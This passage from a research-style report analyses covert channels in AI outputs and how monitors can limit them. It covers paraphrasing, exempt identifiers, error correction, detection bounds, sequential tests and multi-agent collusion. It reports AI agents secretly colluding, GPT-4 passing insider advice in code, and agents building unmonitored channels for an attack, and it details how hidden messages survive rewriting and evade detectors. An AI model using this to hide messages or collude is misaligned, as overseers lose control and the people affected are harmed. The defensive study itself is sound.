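Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged the summaries. A language model checked 600 pairs of texts and found important content missing or changed in 16% of the aggressive paraphrases, compared with 3% of the mild ones. For the "employment" or "job" code, the figure was 24%. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, 12 years became "a decade and a half". The same base model did both the paraphrasing and the checking, so the check may have missed some errors.

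The errors also favoured approval. Anwar and colleagues gave 2,000 summaries with no hidden code to a separate model that decided each loan from the applicant's finances. After aggressive paraphrasing, its overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, which hid a larger drop in correct rejections, from 67% to 59% of the loans it should have rejected. Vague phrases had replaced the exact figures that counted against applicants.

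These codes were simple, and the researchers planted them. Codes that models develop in training may be noisier and easier to disrupt. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail against a real sender.

Paraphrasing may also be an unreliable test for hidden reasoning. Anthropic has trained one copy of a model on another model's reasoning in its original wording and a second copy on a paraphrase, then compared the results. If both copies do equally well, the original may have contained no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on the paraphrase does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code or merely damaged the reasoning.

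A paraphraser can also expose a code instead of erasing it. In another experiment, a model tracked a series of coin flips but wrote "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Anwar and colleagues trained a small paraphraser to make this reasoning useful to a model that didn't know the code, without making it less useful to the model that did. This nearly closed the "steganographic gap", their measure of the difference in how useful the reasoning was to the two models. The method is better suited to reading hidden messages than to blocking them, because the original receiver can still read them.

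### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

Since paraphrasing does some damage, an operator may want to paraphrase only suspicious outputs. Dimgba and Williams's evaluation of STEGOGUARD-LM, a detector and rewriter, shows the drawback of doing so. They collected 160 responses from two small language models and tried three ways of hiding messages in each. The first steered the choice among the eight most likely tokens and carried about one bit per token. The second swapped synonyms and carried one to four bits per response. The third added invisible characters. The main comparison used the 104 responses in which all three methods worked.

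| | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Harmless responses altered | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The system strips invisible characters by a fixed rule, regardless of the detector's output, so that row never changes. For the other two methods, the rewriter worked almost perfectly on anything it received, but the cautious detector failed to send it most of the messages.

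Most of the leaked information was in the token-choice channel, even though more synonym messages passed the cautious detector. The 103 synonym messages that passed held at most 412 bits in total, while the 53 token-choice messages that passed held at least 2,900, since even the shortest responses had more than 50 tokens. An operator who counted only messages would work on the synonym channel first.

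A sender may also switch methods when one fails. In a smaller test with 48 responses and the sensitive detector, a sender who repeated the same attempt got 10 bits through per round, while one who could switch between token choices and synonyms got 19. The gain came from only six responses and wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but it is still a reason to judge a defence by the channel it blocks least well.

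Varying the rewriter at random didn't help. With a fixed rewriter, one of 104 synonym messages survived. When Dimgba and Williams rewrote each response three times with random variation, seven of the 104 messages survived at least once, so a sender who can repeat a message gets several chances. A failed message can also still leak some information. After random rewriting, 54% of the bits that the decoder for token choices returned were correct. That would be unlikely by chance if the bits were independent, but many came from rewrites of the same response, so the result is inconclusive.

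How much rewriting damages harmless text is hard to judge from these tests. In the smaller test, the harmless responses averaged 0.987 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, but two thirds of them were unchanged. The rewritten ones averaged 0.96, and the lowest scored 0.92. A measure like this could easily miss a change from "annual" to "monthly". The same model rewrote the texts and computed the similarity, and no people checked the texts.

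Rewriting every output is the better choice when outsiders can read the destination and small losses of detail do no harm. This is usually true of a public progress update. Small losses do matter in a loan summary, so a form with fixed fields would be safer there.

### What a paraphraser has to leave alone

A paraphraser also needs exemptions, because changing one character of a commit identifier makes it useless and rewording a quotation misquotes the source. Operators therefore tell the paraphraser to copy code, quotations, numbers, names and identifiers exactly, so these can still carry as much hidden information as they could before paraphrasing.

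A 300-word answer that contains one commit identifier is about 1.8 kilobytes long, at six characters per word including spaces. Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of one model's answers at about 0.6 bits per character, so natural-looking prose of this length could carry about 1,100 bits. At their figure of 3 bits per kilobyte, paraphrasing reduces that to about 5 bits, but it leaves the identifier's 160 bits intact.

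| Defence | Bits in the prose | Bits in the identifier | Answers needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1,100 | 160 | 1 |
| Paraphrase the prose and copy the identifier | about 5 | 160 | 2 |
| Paraphrase the prose and have the monitor supply the identifier | about 5 | 0 | 48 |

The identifier makes up about 2% of the text but carries 97% of the bits that remain after paraphrasing. A better paraphraser could remove at most 5 more bits per answer, while checking the identifier against the repository removes up to 160. The zero in the last row again assumes that the agent can't influence the identifier.

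The 5-bit figure comes from the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt tested and isn't an upper limit. An agent that picks five of ten equally relevant facts and chooses their order has 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 options, enough to encode another 14.9 bits. That is nearly three times what the wording carries after paraphrasing, but less than a tenth of what the identifier can carry.

Numbers can carry hidden data in digits that readers don't need. Ten measurements with three superfluous digits each can carry 10 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 100 bits, which the monitor can remove by rounding. It should check the remaining digits against the source data where it can. Copying digits exactly doesn't protect their units, though, so the $18,742 of annual expenses could still have become monthly expenses.

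Quotations need a similar check. If the paraphraser skips everything in quotation marks, the agent can preserve its own wording by putting it in quotation marks. The monitor should exempt a quotation only if it finds the same words in the document that the agent cites. The agent can still convey some information by choosing which passage to quote, but much less than it could in free text.

Code is harder to paraphrase. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two function calls that may or may not be interchangeable. A paraphraser weak enough to trust may not understand the program well enough to tell whether they are. Automatic formatting can standardize the spacing, and a project's coding rules can standardize the order of some parts, but many choices of names and structure remain.

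Another example is a large prime number that a cryptographic program needs. Even if the number is flagged as a possible hidden message, a paraphraser might be unable to produce a different prime to replace it. There are about 2¹⁰¹³ primes with 1,024 binary digits, so the choice of one can carry about 1,013 bits, almost enough for four 256-bit keys. An ordinary program can generate a new prime, or the monitor can require one from a standard cryptographic library. Similarly, the monitor can request the best-known example of an idea instead of an unusual one that the agent picked.

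### Repeated rewriting against error correction

Repeated paraphrasing may not remove the few bits that survive a single round. The best evidence on this comes from research on watermarks, hidden signals that let a company recognise text from its own model. A watermark is in effect a one-bit covert message, so someone trying to remove it faces the same task as the monitor.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman et al., 2023) proves that under certain conditions repeated rewriting can remove any watermark. The method changes a short stretch of text, keeps the change if the answer is still as good, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is close to a random draw from all the good answers to the question. Only a small share of those answers carry the watermark, so the result almost certainly doesn't.

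The proof requires a reliable judge of quality and a way of making changes that can reach any good answer reasonably quickly. In tests on three watermarks, the method lowered detection scores from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above normal to between 0.7 and 1.6, below the usual detection threshold. GPT-4 rated the results only slightly worse than the originals.

This method preserves a text's quality but not its meaning, so a monitor can't simply adopt it. Replacing a student's essay with a different one that would earn the same grade is good enough, but a well-written status report is useless if it says the build passed when the original correctly said it failed.

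The text may also change much more slowly than the proof requires. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) took two answers to the same question and rewrote one of them up to 1,000 times word by word or up to 100 times as a whole document. Language models correctly identified which answer the rewritten text came from in all 4,555 tests. The attacks removed watermarks only 26% of the time, and 10% of the time if human reviewers also had to agree that the quality had survived, partly because even the best automatic judge of quality was right only about 77% of the time.

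The first result matters more for monitoring than the watermark figures. An agent that can choose between two answers to the same question can send one bit, and a receiver who knows both answers could still have read that bit after hundreds of rewrites. These answers differed in content as well as wording, so the result is consistent with the limit set by the entropy of meaning.

A sender can also protect a message from rewriting with an error-correcting code, which spreads each bit over many word choices so that the receiver can recover it even if some choices change. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices between two equally suitable words, and the paraphraser flips a random 40% of them. Each choice can then carry 1 − h(0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits, where h is the binary entropy function, so the agent can still send about 29 bits. The capacity reaches zero only when the paraphraser flips a random half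 of the choices, because the words the receiver sees are then unrelated to the ones the agent chose.

Ordinary error-correcting codes leave patterns that a monitor might detect. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes codes that look random to anyone without the key. Hidden messages that use these codes can survive substitutions in a fixed share of the text, however long it is. Watermarks built from the codes also survive cropping, random substitutions at any rate below one half, and random deletions at any rate below 100%. The codes' secrecy depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, chiefly that a large set of equations is hard to solve when some of the given answers are wrong.

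Later work covers more kinds of change. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) presents codes that withstand a limited share of substitutions, insertions and deletions together. As *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains, all such codes guarantee detection only while the total changes stay within what the code tolerates.

The two lines of research are compatible because error correction protects a message against limited edits, while the proof by Zhang and colleagues puts no limit on how far the text may move from the original. A paraphraser that changes a third of the words may seem thorough to a reader and still leave a usable channel. One that changes nearly everything can break the code, but this kind of paraphraser also introduced errors, such as turning annual expenses into monthly ones.

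An operator who needs a firm limit can keep the agent's original text away from the model that writes the final version. A program reduces the agent's answer to a form with fixed fields, and the model writes new prose from the form alone. The model acts as an ideal paraphraser because its wording can't depend on the agent's. If the form has three fields with 4, 10 and 20 options, there are 800 ways to fill it in, so the answer can carry at most log₂ 800 ≈ 9.6 bits, whatever code the agent uses.

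This works only if a form can hold everything the reader needs. When Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 write new reasoning for mathematics problems from GPT-4's final answers alone, the judge preferred paraphrases of GPT-4's full reasoning. A model can rebuild a status report from a form with little loss, but an explanation rebuilt this way may lack the insight that made the original useful.

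## Detecting an exemption that is being used to send data

Some exemptions remain even after an operator narrows the rules and rewrites the rest of the output, but the operator can still watch how agents use them. Raising an alarm for every odd-looking use would bring back the false positives that led to the exemption, so the monitor should let each output through, record it, and raise an alarm only if odd uses stay more frequent than in honest traffic.

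Suppose the monitor accepts any correctly formatted commit identifier and looks it up in the repository afterwards. In honest reports, 2% of lookups fail because the commit is in an outside library or a colleague has deleted it, so one failed lookup is weak evidence of misuse. But honest agents would rarely produce more than 29 failures in 1,000 reports, so 60 would be a good reason to investigate.

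To detect an exemption that is being used to send data, the monitor has to record every exempt value, along with the rule that let it pass, the time, the agent, the destination and the result of any check. Agents must not be able to edit the record. The operator should measure how often lookups fail in honest use separately for each kind of task, since an agent that updates external libraries will have more failed lookups than one that fixes spelling mistakes.

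Counting works poorly when each use can carry a lot of data. Two made-up identifiers are enough to send a 256-bit key, and two extra failures in a thousand reports are too few for any test of rates to detect. A sender can avoid failed lookups by using only real commits, which reduces the channel from 160 bits per report to about 16. Detection is most useful after the operator has narrowed an exemption so far that a sender needs many uses to send anything valuable.

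### The limit on any test

How well a test can work depends on how much message-carrying traffic differs from honest traffic. The measure is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time with natural logarithms, which give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If D is the divergence across everything the test can see, and α is the test's false-positive rate, then

detection rate ≤ α + √(D/2).

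*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this bound to monitors that see only what AI agents do. In the proof, a test is the set of outputs it flags. The total variation distance between two kinds of traffic is the largest difference between their probabilities of falling in any one set, so a test's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most that distance. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to √(D/2).

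For example, suppose honest agents use two wordings equally often, and a sender with a slightly unbalanced code uses the first one 60% of the time. The divergence for one report is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.02 nats.

With a false-positive rate of 1%, a test on one report can therefore detect at most 0.01 + √0.01 = 11% of such senders. The best test actually catches only 1.2% of the sender's reports, because to stay at 1% false positives it can flag only one in 50 of the reports that use the first wording.

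More data raises the limit, because the divergences of independent reports add up. After 100 reports the total is 2 nats and the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. A test that counts the first wording, still with 1% false positives, would catch this sender about 30% of the time after 100 reports and 98% after 500. Seeing only part of the traffic lowers the limit. According to Ghanem's analysis, a monitor that sees a random quarter of the messages gets at most a quarter of the divergence, which halves the second term of the bound. Recording every exempt use is therefore better than sampling if the operator can afford the storage.

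A better algorithm can't beat the bound using the same data. Against perfectly secure steganography, where D is zero, every test's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Only more information, such as a lookup in the repository, can help.

### The square-root law

A sender whose code doesn't quite match honest traffic can lower the risk of detection by using the code less often. Under the square-root law, the amount the sender can send without being reliably detected grows with the square root of the traffic, so 100 times the traffic allows only 10 times as much hidden data.

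The reason is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose honest agents use one wording in 70% of reports and another in 30%. A sender hides one bit in each of m reports by choosing between the wordings as if tossing a coin, and writes the other n − m reports honestly. The first wording's share falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.2m/n. For a small shift, the divergence per report is roughly the square of the shift divided by 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, so over n reports

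D ≈ n × (0.2m/n)² / 0.42 ≈ 0.095 m²/n.

Keeping D at 0.02 nats, and so the detection rate within 10 percentage points of the false-positive rate, limits the sender to m ≈ 0.46√n:

| Reports | Hidden bits | Bits per report |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 0.0046 |
| 1,000,000 | 458 | 0.00046 |

Sending a 256-bit key would take about 312,000 reports, or ten months at a thousand a day. The sender could hide a bit in every report and finish after 256 reports, but the first wording would then appear about 128 times instead of 179, and a simple count would expose the channel.

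The square root law came out of research on hiding data in images. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker found it for a sender who spreads a message over many images and a monitor that combines weak evidence from all of them. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves that if the message grows faster than √n, detectors with arbitrarily low error rates eventually exist, and if it grows more slowly, every detector eventually becomes useless. The sender and receiver also need to share a secret that grows at least in proportion to the message, so that the receiver knows where to look. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three ways of hiding data in images and four ways of detecting it, and the results closely followed the law.

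However, the law doesn't apply to the exemptions that carry the most data. It assumes that hidden messages disturb the honest frequencies, and a sender who matches those frequencies exactly can send an amount of data proportional to the traffic. In the example, a code that keeps the 70/30 split carries up to 0.88 bits per report, so sending the key takes about 291 reports instead of 312,000, and a test of frequencies can't detect it. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, points out that nobody knows the exact statistics of digital media, which is why the law is a good guide for photographs. An AI system is better able to match the frequencies of its own output, since a language model computes the probability of every word it writes.

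Researchers disagree about how widely the law applies. According to *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013), they disagree mostly about which senders are realistic. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes the larger capacity to the sender's ability to write the cover (the innocent-looking object) instead of altering an existing one. An agent that writes its own status reports has that ability. Timing can be another exception. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) cites a result that messages hidden in the timing of items passing through a queue can be sent at a steady rate if the sender and receiver share a long enough key.

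Even with images, a well-informed sender can hide more data than the square root law predicts. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, describe experiments in which the sender had the monitor's own detector and put the most data into the images it reacted to least. The amount of data the sender could safely hide in n images then grew roughly as n^0.85, for n up to 16,000, so 100 times as many images could carry about 50 times as much data. Growth was generally slower when the two sides had different detectors, even if the sender's was better. An operator should therefore keep the details of a detector private.

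### Repeated testing

A monitor that runs for months tests its traffic over and over, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If a test with a 1% false-positive rate runs on each of 250 independent honest responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.004% per response reduces the chance of at least one false alarm to 1% over the first 250 responses, but that chance rises to 33% after 10,000. The lower rate also makes each test so strict that it misses most weak signals.

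Adding up the evidence doesn't solve the problem if the operator keeps checking the total. If the operator compares the number of failed lookups with a 1% limit every evening, each calculation may be correct, but every check adds another chance that random variation alone will push the number over the limit. The operator could instead test only once, on a date chosen in advance, but a leak might then continue for months before anyone looked.

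### A test that can run indefinitely

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a sequential test for seeded replay that lets an operator check after every response and still limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The test relies on honest mismatches occurring mainly where the two leading tokens nearly tie, which makes a mismatch more suspicious when the gap between them is wide. The test has four steps.

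1. Choose the events to count. The team used 125 honest responses to set seven thresholds for the gap. An event occurs if a response has at least one mismatch where the gap is at or above the threshold. The lowest threshold is zero, so it counts any mismatch, and for Llama-3.2-3B the highest is about 2.3.
2. Measure how often honest responses trigger each event. The team used another 125 honest responses and took a cautious upper limit, q, in place of the observed rate. The chance that any of the seven limits is too low is at most 0.5%.
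3. Keep a running score for each event, starting at 1. After each response, multiply the score by a factor that is above 1 if the event occurred and below 1 if it didn't.
4. Average the seven scores and raise an alarm if the average reaches 200.

The factor in the third step is 1 + λ(A − q), where A is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Before each response, the monitor uses only earlier responses to set λ, which determines how strongly the score reacts. It keeps λ at zero unless the event has occurred at a rate above q, and caps it at 0.5/q so that one response can't cut a score by more than half.

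The same method works for failed lookups, with one event instead of seven. Suppose q is 2% and a sender has raised the failure rate to 6%. The best value of λ is about 2.04, so each failure triples the score and each successful lookup lowers it by about 4%. On average, the score reaches 200 after roughly 200 reports. In practice it takes somewhat longer, because the monitor has to estimate the 6% from the reports.

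With honest traffic, the score doesn't grow on average. If 2% of lookups fail, the average factor is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 1. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who makes only fair bets. A gambler who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars. This bound, called Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%. Adding the 0.5% chance of a bad calibration gives a lifetime limit of 1%.

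A small calibration set makes the test less sensitive. If an event never occurs in 125 honest responses, the cautious limit q is still about 5.6%, and the monitor will miss a sender who triggers the event less often than that. With 1,250 responses and no events, q falls to about 0.6%. Collecting more honest responses is probably the easiest way to improve the test.

### What the sequential test caught and missed

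Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues ran this test on the same streams as the alarm for dangerous tokens. The test flagged every stream from the seed-blind sender, who can't predict the trusted machine's token, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. It flagged no honest streams. With the honest responses in their original order, the average score never rose above about 1.2 on any model, far below 200. However, the streams for each model all reuse the same 250 test responses, so the 1% limit is supported more by the proof than by the absence of false alarms in the experiment.

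Even these quick alarms would come too late to protect a small secret. At the estimated rates and the average length of an honest response, a seed-blind sender could send between 130 and 740 bits before the median alarm. On three of the four models, that is more than enough to send a 256-bit key.

The seed-aware sender, who departs from the trusted machine's token only at near-ties, was harder to catch. The table shows the share of streams that set off an alarm within 250 responses, and the sender's rate in bits per token, as the sender accepts wider gaps:

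| Model | Narrowest gaps | Medium gaps | Widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits | 46% at 0.018 bits | 100% at 0.036 bits |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 bits | 100% at 0.026 bits | 100% at 0.047 bits |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 bits | 0% at 0.024 bits | 2% at 0.046 bits |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 bits | 0% at 0.017 bits | 0% at 0.030 bits |

The test works much better on the first two models because their honest mismatches rarely occur at wide gaps. The other two produce more of these, which raises the honest limits and makes the sender harder to detect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sender at 0.03 bits per token could send about 2,100 bits, enough for eight keys, in 250 responses without triggering an alarm. The researchers acknowledge that rates this low may slow the theft of a whole model enough to matter but don't stop the theft of a password or key.

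The 1% limit holds only if honest traffic still resembles the calibration data. The prompts must come from the same mix, and the model, hardware and software must stay the same. If customers start asking for more poetry and less code, or an engineer updates the serving software, mismatches in honest traffic may become more common and cause a false alarm. The operator then needs to recalibrate.

Calibration must also be done while the server is known to be uncompromised. If an intruder is already sending data, the test will treat the intruder's mismatches as normal. Recalibrating on live traffic has the same weakness, since a sender who slowly increases the rate could have the extra mismatches absorbed into each new baseline. Collecting the new data on a separate, trusted machine with the same hardware and software is safer.

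### The steganographic gap

Some messages are undetectable from the outputs alone, but they may still change what the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues base the steganographic gap on this. They give the same message to the intended receiver and to a trusted model that doesn't know the code, which stands in for the monitor. Both then attempt a task with and without the message. The gap is

(receiver's gain from the message) − (trusted model's gain from the message).

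In the coin-flip experiment, the model's accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when it read its own coded reasoning. A second model that knew only some of the code words gained 37 points, a gap of 15 points, or 29% of the first model's gain. For a model that knew none of the code words, the gap was 92%.

The method doesn't require knowing what honest messages look like, and it can reveal codes that a paraphraser leaves intact. In the loan experiment, the gap ranged from 27 to 52 points across all six codes, including the two that used the meaning of the summary. The gap depends on how much the hidden information helps with the task, so a single decisive bit can produce a large one.

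A weak stand-in can produce a gap even when the message contains no code. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a message that is just a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A competent reader gets the fact right 69% of the time, while a model that can't interpret the measurement and always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points.

The loan experiment had a similar problem. For the code in the headings, the trusted model was right only 48% of the time, partly because the summaries were longer and more hedged than those in its training data. Rewriting each summary in its own style first raised its accuracy to 65% and shrank the gap from 52 points to about 35. The remaining gap was real, but about a third of the original gap came from the model's trouble with an unfamiliar style.

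A weak model can also make the gap too small. If it starts out much worse at the task, it may gain more than the receiver from the readable part of a message. In tests with a lightly encoded text, a smaller model gained so much that the gap was negative, which could hide a real code. An operator should therefore repeat the measurement with several capable models and take a gap seriously if it persists across them. The most advanced model isn't always the best choice. When the receiver was a specially trained version of GPT-4.1, models based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they were similar enough to the receiver to partly read its code.

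The choice of task matters as much as the choice of model. In another test, which used a simple letter-substitution cipher that left numbers unchanged, the gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the mathematics problem and large when it was to spot remarks about being in a test. A second proof shows that for any fixed list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them. A receiver could also store the information and act on it later, or deliberately perform badly during the measurement.

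Above all, to measure the gap the operator needs a copy of the receiver, which they won't have if the receiver is an unknown accomplice reading a public project page. The gap is more practical for checking a model's own reasoning, or messages between two agents that the same operator controls.

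## Agents that collude through permitted messages

Agents collude when they coordinate without their operators' authorisation and conceal it. An operator who runs both the sender and the receiver can read every message between them, and can often inspect both models. But two agents on the same system also have advantages over an intruder and an outside accomplice. They may be copies of one model or have a long history of working together, which makes it easier to agree on a code, and they may need to send only a few bits.

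Ghanem gives the example of a procurement platform where agents for competing firms submit bids. Suppose four agents secretly agree in each round which of them will win, and the other three bid high. Naming the winner takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which the phrasing or timing of a bid can carry. If this raises the price of a contract from $100,000 to $120,000, the buyer pays $20,000 more because of a two-bit message. Two bits of a 256-bit key are almost useless to an intruder, so a defence that slows a channel enough to protect keys may do nothing to stop collusion.

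Each agent's record can look normal on its own. If four firms win in the order A, B, C, D three times in a row, each has won three of 12 contracts, exactly a fair share, and only the sequence is odd. Of the 4¹² ≈ 16.8 million possible sequences of winners, only 4! = 24 are perfect rotations, so chance alone would produce one about once in 700,000 times. Even a perfect rotation doesn't prove collusion, because a firm that has just won a contract may be too busy to bid low for the next one. Colluders could also avoid a rotation by picking each winner with a shared random number, which would leave high prices as the only sign.

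The platform can remove the two-bit message by keeping bids sealed until the deadline and accepting only a rounded price. The agents can still take turns winning, because they can work out whose turn it is from the list of past winners.

### When secret collusion pays

Motwani and colleagues formally describe a group of agents that communicate over channels a monitor can read. A stronger monitor can also see each agent's internal state, and an active one can change messages in transit. The agents collude if they coordinate in ways that break the designer's rules, and they collude secretly if they hide that coordination in messages that look innocuous.

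Each agent has an objective J = g + h, where g is its main goal, such as profit, and h covers the conditions on reaching it, such as not fixing prices. Collusion raises g. It lowers h only if the monitor notices. With made-up numbers:

| Behaviour | g | h | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Open collusion | 120 | −50 | 70 |
| Secret collusion | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Secret collusion scores highest. The argument applies to any process that favours a high J, including training, and doesn't assume that the agents intend to deceive anyone. Honest behaviour ranks above open collusion only if the penalty is larger than the gain, as it is in the table. Motwani and colleagues also give this ranking, but it doesn't follow from the conditions they state.

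A real monitor catches some share p of secret collusion, so the expected score from colluding is 120 − 50p. This falls below the honest score of 100 once p exceeds 40%. In general, collusion lowers the expected score when the detection rate is higher than the gain divided by the penalty. An operator can therefore make up for a mediocre detector with a larger penalty, unless the detector is nearly useless.

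The agents also have to agree on a code, including which choices carry the message and how to encode and decode it, and they can't discuss this openly in front of a monitor. Copies of one model can sometimes agree without discussion if each picks the option that seems most obvious. Economists call such an option a focal point or Schelling point. For example, two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city but haven't arranged a place might both go to the main railway station.

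### From GPT-4 to current agents

In 2024, Motwani and colleagues tested six language models on the skills that secret collusion requires, and GPT-4 was the strongest. Without communicating, it agreed with a copy of itself on a simple code about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16%. It could write text in Base64, a standard way of turning data into letters and digits, and read it back 92% of the time, but it couldn't perform modern encryption without tools. In group tests, GPT-4 agents coordinated through hidden messages without alerting an overseer about 26% of the time.

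In another test, Motwani and colleagues gave GPT-4 inside information about a company and told it not to share this with a user. GPT-4 refused to give investment advice based on the information until the prompt also contained shared knowledge that the overseer seemed to lack and that could serve as a code. It then gave the advice in code. Motwani and colleagues still concluded that the models of the time lacked the more advanced skills, and that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk.

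That conclusion is now out of date. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that frontier agents can improvise covert channels during a task without being given a code. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models with programming tools implemented secure steganography. A weakness at encryption like GPT-4's would matter little to an agent that can run programs.

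Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exploited a flaw in a package manager, a program that installs software, to build unauthorised channels that nobody monitored. About 700 of them then coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale against their operator's wishes. It is weaker evidence about messages hidden in permitted outputs, because the agents bypassed the monitored channels.

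### Collusion learned from a badly specified reward

The agents in most experiments collude because a prompt tells them to. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew, Matthews and colleagues investigated whether hidden communication could arise without such a prompt. The 2024 version describes the result as the first demonstration that robust steganographic collusion can arise indirectly from optimisation pressure, meaning that training for a different goal can produce it.

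Two agents could gradually develop a code through training without anyone designing it. Suppose one agent summarises job applications and another predicts which applicants will stay for five years. Training rewards both for correct predictions, and penalises the summariser if an overseer finds the applicant's age in the summary. If age helps with the prediction, and the summariser happens to use "seasoned" slightly more often for older applicants, the other agent can learn to make slightly better predictions from that word. The overseer doesn't penalise the word because it doesn't state an age. Training then strengthens the summariser's tendency to use the word for older applicants and the predictor's tendency to rely on it.

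The overseer's penalty leaves the incentive to pass on the age in place and only favours ways of doing so that the overseer misses. A better overseer would catch "seasoned", but training might then settle on a subtler signal. The operator could instead change the reward so that knowing the age no longer helps, for instance by scoring each prediction only against those for other applicants of the same age. Paraphrasing is less dependable because, as Rose and colleagues and Ghanem both note, these codes can survive it.

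### Detecting collusion from messages

Collusion detectors differ mainly in the data they need. Those that need the least use only the agents' messages. Audit the Whisper (Tailor, 2025) combines several statistical tests on text from repeated runs with the same group of agents and adds up the evidence over time. Ghanem points out that the detector adapts only to variations within a fixed family of codes, and that its test environments had no tools for the agents to use.

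Ghanem proposes a framework for detecting collusion between agents that belong to different companies, where no operator can inspect the others' models. It combines the text of messages with their timing and the pattern of tool calls. One of its tests shuffles the agents' identities. Suppose firm B tends to win whenever firm A's bid contains the word "pleased". The test randomly swaps the firms' names within the records many times and checks whether the link is stronger in the true records than in nearly all the shuffled ones. If the agents aren't coordinating, it shouldn't matter which name belongs to which record. But some firms win more often because they charge less, so a platform would have to compare similar firms or similar contracts.

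Ghanem also wants to test the detector against colluders who keep changing their code to evade it, which is much harder than detecting a fixed set of codes. The experiment has not yet produced measurements, so nobody knows how well the framework works.

A language model that reads the conversation is easier to set up, but it can fail badly. Rose and colleagues tested this with a game of blackjack. One agent counts the cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when the remaining deck favours the players, so that the partner can raise its bets. The two invent a new code before each game. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games even with examples of collusion from other tasks. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every game, including the honest ones. The signal is tiny, at most eight bits in a game of eight hands if it only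 distinguishes a good deck from a bad one.

### Detecting collusion from behaviour

Colluding agents have to act on what they tell each other, so another approach is to look at who benefits. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that divide up things such as software tasks, meeting times or hospital patients. An agent's regret is how much more reward it could have earned by changing only its own action. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus that of the suspected colluders.

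Suppose four agents divide up software tasks. Two of them share a private channel and end up with a regret of 0.05 each, while the other two end up with 0.25 each. The difference, 0.20, is the coalition advantage, meaning the pair got a better deal. The pair might have been lucky, so Nakamura and colleagues compare the result with runs in which all the agents use one public channel.

The study tested 19 models. In one condition, two agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude. In another, they were also told to maximise their joint reward. A separate model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

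| Change from the runs with only a public channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a secret channel. The count of 11 out of 19 only weakly supports this. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would still rise about a third of the time. The probability of 15 or more is only 1%, so the effect of the instruction is much clearer. A private channel also gives two agents more room to communicate, which could help an honest pair divide work better. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of this extra room from the effect of secrecy.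 Giving the control group a second public channel would help separate them.

The two measures also disagree about individual cases. Some agents planned to collude in their messages but often chose honest actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless. An operator who reads only the messages would get false alarms from the first group and miss the second.

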